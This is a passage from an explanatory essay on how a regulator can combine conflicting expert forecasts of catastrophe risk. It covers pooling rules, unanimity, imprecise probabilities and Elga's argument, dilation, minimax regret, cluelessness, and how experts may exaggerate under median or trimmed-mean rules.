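This can change the regulator's decision. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. If the sceptics say 0.1% and the concerned say 25%, safeguards score 80.24 + 0.5 × 59.76, or about 110, and strict restriction wins with a lower score of 100. If both groups instead say "somewhere between 0.1% and 25%", the credal set, including mixtures, is the same, but safeguards score about 92 and win.

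Someone with such preferences can't let a committee merge the forecasts first and decide afterwards. Gajdos and Vergnaud prove this in general, and an extreme case shows why. Suppose one expert is certain the winter will be snowy and the other is certain it won't. Their conflict makes the bet worth 1/2 − α/2. To replace their reports with a common range, the committee needs a range that makes the bet equally unattractive. The widest range, from 0 to 1, makes it worth 1/2 − θ/2, so if α exceeds θ, no common range makes the bet unattractive enough.

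The model assumes two equally reliable experts who have finished their discussions. Under its Dominance condition, if the decision maker prefers one option when both experts hold the first expert's view, and also when both hold the second's, the decision maker must prefer it when each expert holds their own view. This prevents the decision maker from trusting the experts less because they disagree. Suppose each expert gives a single distribution, there are at least three possible outcomes, and the decision maker minimises expected loss. Dominance and respect for unanimous forecasts then together require the decision maker to use the arithmetic mean of the two distributions.

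### Agreement for opposite reasons

All the rules in this section so far satisfy the unanimity principle, because curving, weighting or shifting the expected losses can't reverse a ranking that every expert shares. In 2021 the economist Lorenzo Stanca started from unanimity and derived a rule from it. He assumed that the experts share the decision maker's values and differ only in their probabilities, but he did not require the decision maker to minimise expected loss. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) describes the result as an additive rule that resembles the smooth ambiguity model. Someone who accepts unanimity but wants to penalise disagreement therefore has a principled reason to use such a rule.

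Bommier and colleagues reject the unanimity principle as a starting point. In their example, a chief executive must decide whether to pursue a project that returns −10 in a bad state, 0 in a neutral state and +10 in a good state. The first expert is sure the neutral state will occur. The second rules out the neutral state and thinks the other two are equally likely. Both expect an average return of 0, the same as from no project, so under the unanimity principle the executive must be indifferent.

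They consider this unanimity spurious because the experts agree only about the average. The first expert might be right that the project can't make a profit, and the second that it could well make a loss. A cautious executive who believed both would turn the project down.

Bommier and colleagues turn this into a condition they call *disagreement aversion*. If every expert considers a sure result at least as good as an option, and the experts disagree about the option's distribution of results, the decision maker must strictly prefer the sure result. In the example, this requires a strict preference for no project, while unanimity requires indifference. No rule that handles undisputed risks in a standard way can satisfy both conditions.

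The smooth model calculates each expert's expected result and then averages those results cautiously. Bommier and colleagues' rule reverses the order. It first averages the experts' probabilities of reaching each level of return, giving more weight to the lower probability, and then calculates the expected result. For example, the executive might give three-quarters of the weight to whichever expert is more pessimistic about a given level.

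| Return | First expert | Second expert | Cautious average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| At least 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The project then has a 37.5% chance of losing 10, a 50% chance of breaking even and a 12.5% chance of gaining 10, for an expected return of −2.5. If the executive instead applied the three-quarters weight to the two expected returns, the result would be 0, since both are 0.

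This cautious distribution lies outside the credal set, even if the set includes every mixture of the two experts' views, because every such mixture makes a gain of 10 exactly as likely as a loss of 10. The argument therefore depends on whether the truth might lie outside everything the experts have proposed. Bommier and colleagues concede that unanimity would be natural if the executive could be sure one expert was right, but they are thinking of disputes that suggest none of them is. That is a fair reading of many scientific disagreements, but it doesn't show that the experts have been too optimistic. Both could instead have underestimated the chance of a gain, and the executive assumes the worse out of caution.

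The two orders of averaging can move a decision in opposite directions. In a savings problem from the same paper, a person earns 2 now and will earn 0, 1 or 3 later. One expert is sure it will be 1. The other gives 0 a 60% chance and 3 a 40% chance, for an average of 1.2. With the utility function in the example, the best amount to save is half the difference between current income and average future income, so the first expert recommends saving 0.5 and the second 0.4. With equal weights on the experts and no aversion to their disagreement, the best amount is 0.45.

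Under rules that respect unanimity, more aversion lowers savings towards 0.4. The second expert's forecast is so risky that it implies lower expected utility, so it gets more weight, and that expert advises saving less. Under the alternative rule, more aversion raises savings, up to 0.8 in the limit, well above what either expert recommends. The person would be acting on a 60% chance of earning nothing and a 40% chance of earning 1. If either expert is right, saving 0.5 would be better than saving 0.8.

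The regulator's table can't show this conflict, because it has only two outcomes. Two groups with different probabilities can expect the same loss from an option only if its loss is the same in both outcomes, as with strict restriction, and then they have nothing to disagree about. In a realistic table, which would have more outcomes, experts might all favour the same safeguards while some feared terrorist misuse, others feared accidents, and each group thought the other danger negligible. Adding together the danger each group feared would make the technology look worse than any of them believed.

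Both lines of work imply that a panel should report more than its conclusion. Gajdos and Vergnaud want commissions to report divergent opinions in detail, because merging them obscures the difference between conflict and vagueness. Bommier and colleagues want each expert to submit a separate assessment, even when they all recommend the same action.

### Confidence that differs by subject

Hill (2024), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, also denies that a group should automatically respect unanimity, but tries to keep the idea that it should preserve its members' common ground. In his example, the two members of a central bank committee, Laura, a labour market specialist, and Ray, a real estate specialist, estimate the probability that a rise in interest rates will do only limited harm to each sector.

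| Limited harm to | Laura | Ray | Arithmetic mean, equal weights | Geometric mean, equal weights | Hill's rule, specialists trusted three times as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both sectors | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Laura and Ray agree that the chance of limited harm to both sectors is 9%, but each reaches that figure through a low estimate for the sector they know less about. The arithmetic mean is still 9% whatever weights the committee uses. It also gives each person one weight for all subjects, so the committee can't use it to defer to Laura on labour and Ray on real estate.

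Under Hill's approach, each member reports a nested series of sets of distributions. The smallest set contains only the member's best guess, and larger sets leave out the judgements the member is less confident in. The members compromise by setting aside their less confident judgements until the rest are consistent, and the group adopts what follows from every acceptable compromise.

In the simplest case, each candidate distribution receives a penalty for its squared distance from each member's probability on each subject, multiplied by the member's confidence on that subject. The group's best guess is the candidate with the smallest total penalty. If each specialist is three times as confident on their own subject as the other member is, the probability for labour is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the probability for real estate is also 0.7. Both members regard the two effects as independent,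 so the probability for both sectors is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they did not believe the effects were independent, and had little confidence in their shared 9%, the figure would be 0.4, the lowest possible when each probability is 0.7. On either calculation, a committee that would have rejected the rise at 9% might now approve it.

The familiar averages are special cases. If members' confidence falls off with the squared distance from their best guess, equally on all subjects, the group's best guess is the arithmetic mean. If it falls off with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the best guess is the geometric mean. The choice between the averages, which changed the regulator's decision from safeguards to doing nothing in the first section, then depends on how sure the experts are that the truth isn't some distance from their estimate. An expert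 who reports only "25%" hasn't provided this information.

Hill chooses actions using a version of maximin in which the set of probabilities grows with the stakes. With equal confidence and squared distances, the regulator's best guess is 12.55%, and wider sets extend evenly on both sides of it. For a small trial, the regulator might use the best guess alone and require safeguards. For higher stakes, it would demand more confidence and so use a wider set. Once that set reached 1 in 6, maximin would select strict restriction. This explains why the same person might reasonably average the experts in one case and plan for the worst in another. But the schedule linking stakes to confidence is a matter of taste, like g or α, so a regulator who wanted strict restriction could get it by choosing a steep schedule.

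### Pooling before or after new evidence

Another conflict concerns learning. Lohn preferred logarithmic pooling because it gives the same answer whether updating happens before or after pooling. Yang calls this property Commutativity. He shows that if a rule has it, respects unanimity and values an option more whenever every expert does, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the decision maker always adopts the beliefs of one particular expert.

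Hill proves that his rule gives the same result in either order. It avoids dictatorship because it gives up unanimity on single questions, and it also uses a different method of updating, designed for sets held with different degrees of confidence. The geometric mean also avoids dictatorship by giving up unanimity on single questions, as when it turned Laura and Ray's unanimous 9% into 25%.

Yang keeps unanimity but gives up full Commutativity, which he thinks ignores evidence about the experts themselves. In his example, Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then an outbreak occurs. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions, and has no other reason to prefer either expert, would give each possibility 50%. Someone who averaged the original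 forecasts and then updated would give a mild outbreak only about 9%, because Bob had predicted an outbreak and Alice had thought one unlikely. Yang would require combining opinions before and after the update to give the same result only when the experts had given the same probability to every outcome that the evidence has ruled out, because then the evidence reveals nothing about who is the better forecaster. This weaker condition is compatible with the arithmetic mean.

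The same reasoning explains why the regulator's arithmetic mean in the first section was five points higher when the regulator averaged before updating. The concerned group considered the new finding about 1.5 times as likely as the sceptics did, so averaging first raised that group's weight from 50% to about 60%, which accounts for the whole difference. A regulator who wants the groups' track records to count should welcome the increase, but one who has already fixed the weights for good reasons and doesn't want a single finding to change them has grounds to prefer the geometric mean.

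## Arguments for expected value and replies to them

The main rival to all these rules is the view that the regulator should minimise expected loss using a single probability of catastrophe. The regulator would reach that probability by treating the experts' forecasts like any other evidence and weighing them with everything else it knows. How far apart the experts are would matter only if it changed that probability.

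Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends this view for perfectly rational people. Two regulators could still read the same forecasts and reasonably settle on 2% and 10%, provided each has a precise probability, because he doesn't claim that the evidence always picks out one correct number.

Elga himself illustrates the strong intuition against always assigning a single probability. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why the probability that toothpaste comes next should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't settle it. Many philosophers conclude that one should instead assign a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga replies that nobody has explained how a rational person could act on a range.

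### Turning down a certain gain

Elga's argument has two premises:

1. Suppose a perfectly rational person knows that two bets are coming, one after the other, which together guarantee a profit. If their opinion doesn't change in between, they will take at least one.
2. No acceptable rule for acting on a range of probabilities guarantees this.

He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. In his example, the first bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse, so taking both earns $5 whatever the weather. The regulator could face a similar pair of measures. The table gives their gains compared with adopting neither.

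| Measure | Gain if harmless | Gain if dangerous | Expected gain, sceptics | Expected gain, concerned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast-track approval | 15 | −90 | 14.90 | −11.25 |
| Inspections | −10 | 100 | −9.89 | 17.50 |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 5.01 | 6.25 |

Because the two groups disagree about each measure, maximality and E-admissibility allow the regulator to decline fast-track approval on Monday and inspections on Tuesday. If it declines both, it gains nothing, whereas adopting both would have gained at least 5 in either case. A regulator with one probability can't make this mistake, because it would decline fast-track approval only if that probability were at least 1 in 7, and inspections only if it were at most 1 in 11.

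Elga considers several repairs. One is to act as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range, but this brings back the precision that the range was supposed to avoid. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that declining fast-track approval makes the regulator more confident of danger. But the regulator's choice is not evidence of danger, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence that it will rain. A third is to follow a plan, or to judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga objects that once the first measure is no longer available, the second has the same consequences as if it had been the only one, so someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

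The best reply is that some rules avoid the problem by looking ahead. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin this way in *Unsharp sharpness*. Each measure alone has a negative worst expected gain, so a regulator using maximin would decline it. But a regulator that knows it will keep using maximin can predict its second choice. If it has adopted fast-track approval, it will add inspections, because they raise the worst expected gain from −11.25 to about 5. If it has declined fast-track approval, it will decline inspections too and gain nothing. Its first choice is therefore between a worst expected gain of about 5 and a gain of 0, so it adopts both measures.

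Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point. The reply also works for the smooth ambiguity model and the Hurwicz rule, which rank every combination of measures in a single order and always rank taking both above taking neither. An agent who uses minimax regret doesn't need to look ahead. The agent declines a measure only if its largest expected loss exceeds its largest expected gain. This can't be true of both measures when the pair gains under every distribution, because under the distribution where one measure loses most, the other must gain more than that loss.

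Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people offered two bets in turn can predict their response to the second well enough to use it in deciding about the first. Suppose someone has no firm opinion on whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day. They might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, but on a whim they could just as easily have refused. Mahtani considers such instability typical of people with imprecise probabilities. Her objection has less force against an agency that has published its rule and must follow it, though a change of minister could still make the agency unpredictable.

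Looking ahead can't solve the problem for maximality or E-admissibility, because neither rule determines the second choice. Isaac Levi accepted the consequence and denied that a rational person must use the same probability distribution in both decisions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

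A reader called Evan suggested a simpler solution in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Anyone who knows that both bets are coming can choose among four options (the first, the second, both or neither) and rule out taking neither. Elga would classify this as judging the sequence, and his objection would apply when the second bet is offered. A regulator can avoid the objection in practice by putting both measures in one bill, so that there is no second decision.

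### When learning makes the range wider

Elga made this concession but complained that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. This happens because of *dilation*, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities whatever its result. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011), which cites earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, gives an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After it, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the first result might determine the second, and nobody knows how.

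Something similar could happen to the regulator. Suppose both groups now agree that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and that a safety test is equally likely to give a high or a low score. One group thinks a high score would raise the probability to 19% and a low score would reduce it to 1%. The other group thinks the reverse. Before the test, both expect safeguards to lose 68 and the other two options to lose 100, so every rule selects safeguards. After either score, the groups' estimates range from 1% to 19%. The largest expected loss from safeguards is then 111.2, so maximin selects strict restriction.

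The regulator knows in advance that it will lose 100 if it runs the test. It expects to lose 68 if it doesn't, so it should accept a loss of up to 32 to avoid seeing the score. A regulator that gave the two groups equal weight and minimised expected loss would still be at 10% after either score and would keep the safeguards. More generally, someone with a single distribution never expects free information to make their decisions worse. The argument for expected value is that a rule for public decisions shouldn't penalise learning, and that only a single distribution guarantees this.

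Other rules have the same problem to different degrees. With equal weights, the smooth ambiguity model keeps the safeguards after the test at g = 2 but switches to restriction at g = 10. Minimax regret also keeps them here. But if the groups agree on 17.5% and each score would move one group to 0% and the other to 35%, minimax regret plans to restrict whatever the score, then switches to safeguards once the score is known. Maximality allows only safeguards before the first test and all three options afterwards, so it loses its original ranking without reversing it.

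Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversals with two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie must pick one group's distribution before the test. Safeguards then lose 68 on average, whichever group the bookie picks. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the score and can always choose the group that finds it alarming, so restriction is the safer choice. Updating every distribution and then applying maximin is right for the second game but not always for the first. The first game seems the better model for the regulator, which has no opponent who can change the experts' views to suit the result. So the regulator should keep to its original plan. It would then have to defend safeguards to a group that puts the danger at 19% and wants restriction.

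Another solution is to enlarge the set of distributions until plans made before and after learning agree. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called sets with the required structure *rectangular*. Bastianello and colleagues show how to construct one by combining one expert's probabilities for the test results with other experts' interpretations of each result. In the regulator's case, this adds an imaginary expert who finds both scores alarming and so puts the probability at 19% before the test. A regulator using maximin then chooses restriction from the start.

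The plan is now consistent, but it overrules both groups, who agreed on 10% and preferred safeguards. Bastianello and colleagues give a climate example in which a unanimous preference is also overruled. The experts agree on a one-in-three chance that the climate is only weakly sensitive to carbon dioxide, but know nothing about how the remaining probability divides between medium and high sensitivity. One policy yields 10 if sensitivity is low, and another yields 10 if it is medium or high. Every expert prefers the second, which is twice as likely to succeed. If the experts will first learn whether sensitivity is high, the enlarged set contains distributions that make low sensitivity certain, and maximin selects the first policy. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result as reflecting the added ambiguity, but a minister might find it hard to explain.

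In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein built a general critique on such cases. They argued that ambiguity-averse people who choose over time end up changing their plans, letting sunk costs influence them or turning down free information, and that this behaviour is hard to call rational. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that people who know their preferences will change can sensibly plan around the change, and that avoiding information is a way for them to commit themselves. His reply shows that the regulator who pays to avoid the test is not confused, but it doesn't justify spending public money on something both groups would call a waste.

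### Complete-class theorems

Supporters of expected value often cite a *complete-class theorem* proved by Abraham Wald, who also proposed maximin. An option is *dominated* if some other option, or a lottery among others, does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. Wald showed that when there are finitely many options and outcomes, every option that is not dominated minimises expected loss for some probability distribution. If nobody should choose a dominated option, it seems to follow that everyone should choose as if they had a single distribution.

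The reply is that the theorem doesn't determine which probability distribution to use. Each of the regulator's three options is best at some probability, so none is dominated, and the regulator can use maximin or minimax regret and still satisfy the theorem. Grünwald and Halpern add that maximin often leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value with a "maximum entropy" prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow and which few people consider especially pessimistic.

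The theorem rules out more when it applies to a whole series of choices. Declining both fast-track approval and inspections is dominated, so no probability of catastrophe would justify it. But restricting the technology after either test score is not dominated, since it suits anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 1 in 6. That plan is wrong because neither group's probability was that high before the test. A theorem about dominance can't rule it out for that reason, because the theorem doesn't use the experts' forecasts.

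### An extra option that changes the choice

Minimax regret faces an objection of its own. Suppose someone proposes that the regulator subsidise the technology. The subsidy would gain 150 if there is no catastrophe and lose 2,000 if there is one. The sceptics expect it to gain 147.85, and the concerned group expects it to lose 387.5.

| Option | Regret, sceptics | Regret, concerned | Largest regret | Largest regret without the subsidy |
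|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave alone | 148.9 | 150 | **150** | 150 |
| Require safeguards | 168.3 | 40 | 168.3 | **40** |
| Restrict strictly | 247.9 | 0 | 247.9 | 99 |
| Subsidise | 0 | 287.5 | 287.5 | – |

The subsidy has the largest regret, so the regulator rejects it. But the sceptics now compare every other option with the subsidy, which raises their regret for each by about 149. The largest regret from safeguards rises from 40 to 168.3, while the largest from leaving the technology alone stays at 150 because it comes from the concerned group. The regulator therefore switches from safeguards to leaving the technology alone.

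An industry lobby could exploit this by getting a subsidy onto the list of options, without persuading anyone that the subsidy is wise. A subsidy that gains about 132 if there is no catastrophe would be enough. If choices should not depend on options that the regulator rejects anyway, minimax regret is a bad rule. Halpern and Leung compare each option with the best choice for someone who knew the outcome, but this doesn't avoid the problem. With both weights at 1, adding the same subsidy changes their rule's choice from restriction to safeguards.

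Defenders can reply that a forgone benefit is a real loss. If a subsidy is possible and the sceptics are right, the regulator gives up more by requiring safeguards than it would if no subsidy were available. That is a reason to include every serious option, but it doesn't help decide which options are serious. The regulator would have to fix the list before calculating regrets. It could, for example, include only what its legal mandate allows, but then whoever wrote the mandate would influence the result.

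The other rules do not have this problem. The Hurwicz rule and the smooth ambiguity model, like maximin, score each option only on its own losses. Maximality and E-admissibility compare options, but removing a rejected option never changes which of the others are acceptable.

### Where the set of distributions ends

People use ranges because a single number would be arbitrary. But the evidence seems to determine the two ends of a range no better than it determines a single number, so a critic can conclude that a range replaces one arbitrary choice with two. In the toothpaste case, someone who uses maximin with a range of 10% to 80% would pay at most $10 for a ticket worth $100 if toothpaste comes next, and would sell such a ticket for no less than $80. If it is strange for rationality to require a price of exactly $45, as it would under the midpoint rule, it is also strange for it to require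 limits of exactly $10 and $80.

Grünwald and Halpern reply that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, as when the rules of a game make an event impossible. But nothing comparable separates a forecast of 25% from one of 26%. Letting distributions belong to the set to different degrees would soften the boundary, but Grünwald and Halpern note that those degrees could serve as weights. Weighting the distributions combines them into one, which brings back ordinary expected value. Hill's nested sets avoid this only because his rule doesn't turn confidence into probability.

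A third possibility is that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of "tall". Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that imprecise probabilities understood in this way also escape Elga's argument. This vagueness would matter little in most decisions. Maximin restricts the technology whether the top of the range is 20%, 25% or 30%, and the exact boundary matters only near 16.7%. But defenders of expected value can make the same reply, because each option is best across a wide range of probabilities. Neither rule needs exact probabilities, so the objection doesn't favour either.

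### The case against precision

Rejecting these objections isn't in itself a reason to avoid precise probabilities, but one such reason concerns modesty. The philosopher Gordon Belot described problems that no rational method is likely to solve, and showed that someone who updates a precise distribution must be certain beforehand that they will solve them. *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* argues that this criticism doesn't straightforwardly apply to people with imprecise probabilities.

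Another reason is that there is little evidence about the distant effects of actions. For anyone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live, an action's effects over thousands of years might outweigh its immediate ones. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether two outcomes must always be either equally likely or one more likely than the other, or whether the answer can be "none of the above".

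In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that if long-run effects dominate, reasonable probabilities for them are very imprecise, and maximality is the right rule for such cases, then an altruist need not prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty about long-run effects *cluelessness*.

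Suppose that, besides the losses in the regulator's table, the reasonable distributions put the long-run difference between any two options anywhere from −10,000 to +10,000. The differences in the table would then be too small for any option to beat another under every distribution. Maximality would keep even the previously rejected total ban, which has a loss of 150. Maximin would still rank the options, but the worst long-run forecast would determine the ranking.

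One response is to keep using expected value and assume that the unknown effects cancel out. If an unforeseen consequence is as likely to help as to harm, its expected value is zero and the choice can be made from the table. Defenders of Mogensen's view can reply that this works only when we have no reason to expect either help or harm. Someone wondering whether strict regulation would make governments wiser or more oppressive over the next thousand years has reasons to expect each outcome, and no grounds for thinking that those reasons balance exactly.

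Another response is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to everyday choices such as eating a sandwich, which have unforeseeable consequences too. DiGiovanni's side can accept that beliefs about everyday choices are imprecise but say that this seldom affects the decision, because one option is better across the whole range of probabilities. The dispute then depends on how wide the ranges are, which neither side can measure.

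The debate was still open in the summer of 2026. Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP* invited critiques of DiGiovanni's "unawareness argument", according to which people know too little about the long-run consequences of their actions to say which action does more good. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced on 29 August that Elliott Thornley had won, out of 76 entries, with an essay on third actions and mixed actions. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. According to *Results*, they saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. All three had a stake in the question, so their reaction is better evidence of how firmly people hold these positions than of who is right.

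### Which rules each argument affects

| Argument | Maximality and E-admissibility | Maximin | Minimax regret | Smooth ambiguity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning down a certain gain | Yes, unless the regulator decides both measures together | No, if it looks ahead | No | No, if it looks ahead |
| Learning upsets the plan | Yes, the recommendation can lapse | Yes | Yes | Yes, if aversion is strong |
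| A rejected option changes the choice | No | No | Yes | No |
| The boundary is arbitrary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the weights and the curve |
| Cluelessness | Yes | Only in that extreme forecasts decide | Only in that extreme forecasts decide | Only in that the weights decide |

The table omits complete-class theorems because they add nothing to the argument in its first row. They rule out only dominated choices, and the rules that look ahead already avoid those in Elga's case.

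Two of the objections apply to every alternative to expected value, but the one about boundaries also applies to a single probability, so the strongest general argument for expected value is the one about learning. That argument is strongest when the regulator will receive evidence that the experts interpret in opposite ways, and it has no force when the regulator must make one decision with no further evidence. A regulator who accepts the argument must still choose a number, and the arithmetic and geometric averages of the two forecasts lead to different decisions.

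## How experts may exaggerate once they know the rule

When an agency publishes its decision rule, its choices become predictable, but experts can also work out which forecast leads to which decision. Experts who care about the decision may then report a number they don't believe.

Suppose the concerned group, which honestly believes 25%, wants strict restriction, and the sceptics honestly report 0.001. The report q that the concerned group needs depends on the rule:

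- **Maximin.** Restriction wins when the largest expected loss from safeguards, 20 + 480q, is more than 100, so q must exceed 1/6, or 0.167, whatever the sceptics report.
- **Equal-weight average.** The average, (q + 0.001)/2, must exceed 1/6, so q must exceed 0.332.
- **Minimax regret.** Restriction has a regret of 99 under the sceptics' report. Safeguards have a regret of (20 + 480q) − 100 = 480q − 80 under the concerned group's report. Restriction wins when 480q − 80 > 99, so q must exceed 179/480, or 0.373.

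Under maximin, the extreme group gets restriction by telling the truth. To get the same result, it has to exaggerate by about 8 percentage points under the average and about 12 under minimax regret. These two rules give the group less power but more reason to exaggerate.

The sceptics can do little by exaggerating in return. Even if they reported zero, the last two thresholds would rise only to 0.333 and 0.375. Averaging the odds geometrically gives the sceptics the advantage instead. The concerned group would then have to claim 97.6%, and the sceptics could still get the technology left alone by reporting one in a million.

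### Why a median resists exaggeration

An expert has *single-peaked* preferences if they have one favourite value for the panel to adopt and like other values less the further those values are from it on either side. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by reporting something other than their favourite value. The median is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. An expert whose favourite is above the median can't raise the median by reporting an even higher number, and reporting a number below the median can only move it down, further from their favourite.

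Moulin (1980) proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that every strategy-proof rule of this kind that is efficient and treats people alike takes the median of their ballots, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There must be fewer fixed ballots than people.

With two groups, the regulator can therefore add one fixed ballot. If it sets the ballot at 10%, the median of 0.1%, 10% and 25% is 10%, and the regulator requires safeguards however much either group exaggerates. The drawback is that the median is the regulator's own number whenever the groups' reports fall on opposite sides of it. If the fixed ballot is 100%, the median is the higher of the two reports, which maximin uses in this example. So maximin is strategy-proof here too, provided the experts share the regulator's losses.

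That condition matters because, under a median rule, experts report the number they want the panel to adopt, which may not be what they believe. An expert who believes the probability is 5% but would profit from restriction wants a result above 1/6 and will report a number above 1/6. The guarantee also weakens when experts report several numbers at once, such as probabilities for accidents, misuse and no harm. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* shows that the median's usual properties hold only for one-dimensional problems.

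### Averages and trimmed averages

Panels often try to limit exaggeration by discarding the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, show that this can fail. They study a *strong equilibrium*, a set of reports that no group of participants could change together to their benefit. In this equilibrium, under the mean and every trimmed mean except the median, participants who want a lower result report the bottom of the scale and those who want a higher one report the top.

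Their theorem gives the following results for a panel of five experts whose honest estimates are 0.1%, 0.1%, 10%, 25% and 25%, if each wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their own.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if all are strategic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 12.0% | 25% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 11.7% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |

Strategic reporting changes the decision from safeguards to restriction under both means. The three lower experts all report zero, barely below what two of them believe, while the other two can report 75 points above their honest estimates. Louis and colleagues prove that less trimming leaves the strategic result closer to the middle of the scale. For a probability the middle is 50%, so averaging strategic reports tends to overstate rare dangers.

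The regulator could also limit which reports it accepts. With a cap of 30%, the two concerned experts would report 30% and the others zero, for a mean of 12%, almost the same as the honest mean. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, gives a similar general result for committee members with private information and partly shared interests. If that information is uniformly distributed and the planner chooses the permitted reports optimally, the average does better than the median. But a cap of 30% would also prevent an expert who believed 60% from reporting it.

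### Tests in the laboratory and on the ski slope

Louis and colleagues tested the three rules on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different favourite number, which the whole group knew, and earned more the closer the result was to it. Students could see one another's votes and revise their own until time ran out.

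| Average distance, in points | Mean | Mean without the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vote from own favourite, everyone | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Vote from own favourite, middle member | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Vote from own favourite, two outermost members | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Result from the middle member's favourite | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Trimming made no significant difference to honesty overall, though it slightly reduced exaggeration by the outermost members. The median increased honesty mainly in the middle member. Under the median, the outermost members still exaggerated about as much as under the mean, probably because their votes could rarely change the result. A regulator that uses a median can therefore trust the panel's result more than the individual reports, and shouldn't apply maximin to those reports afterwards.

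Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had participants divide a budget among public projects. Participants voted strategically under the mean rule when the equilibrium was easy to work out, but results under an adjusted median rule were mixed.

Freestyle skiing provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Until the 2018/19 season, the international ski federation averaged the scores of five halfpipe judges. It then moved to six or occasionally seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026). Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more, on a 100-point scale, than other judges gave the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, too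 small to distinguish from zero.

Krumer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to trimming, and they calculate that the larger panel alone could have reduced the bias by at most 20%. But the fall of 0.24 points isn't statistically significant in the full sample. It is significant in the men's finals, where the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105, but the bias hardly changed in the women's finals. The federation also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores a season later, which could explain some of the fall.

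Judges may respond to trimming more than students do because the official results show whose score was deleted, and judges have careers to protect. But the tasks also differed, since the students were choosing a number they liked and the judges were scoring a performance they had just watched. Neither study measures exaggeration in estimates of AI risk, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much of the gap between 0.1% and 25% is strategic.

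### Advisers with opposite interests

Economists call advice *cheap talk* if the expert loses nothing by giving it and the listener can't check it. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults experts with perfect information and known biases. In their model, a single biased expert holds back much of what they know. Adding a second expert who is biased in the same direction never helps, while adding one with the opposite bias always does. Even then the experts don't reveal everything, though they may if the debate allows a rebuttal. In an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan also say that a cabinet of extremists has no value.

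This supports hearing both the sceptics and the concerned, and letting each side answer the other. But the model assumes that both experts know the truth and disagree only because of their interests. If much of the disagreement that remained after the 2023 debates was sincere, the experts had no shared knowledge of the truth for a rebuttal to reveal.

### Forecasting for a reputation

Experts who don't care about the decision may still care about looking well informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) find that such experts typically don't want to report their information truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of it. Their reports needn't be extreme, however. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, the same economists show that forecasters move their forecasts towards the prior average if their audience takes them at their word. If the audience understands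 their incentives, the forecasts become imprecise instead.

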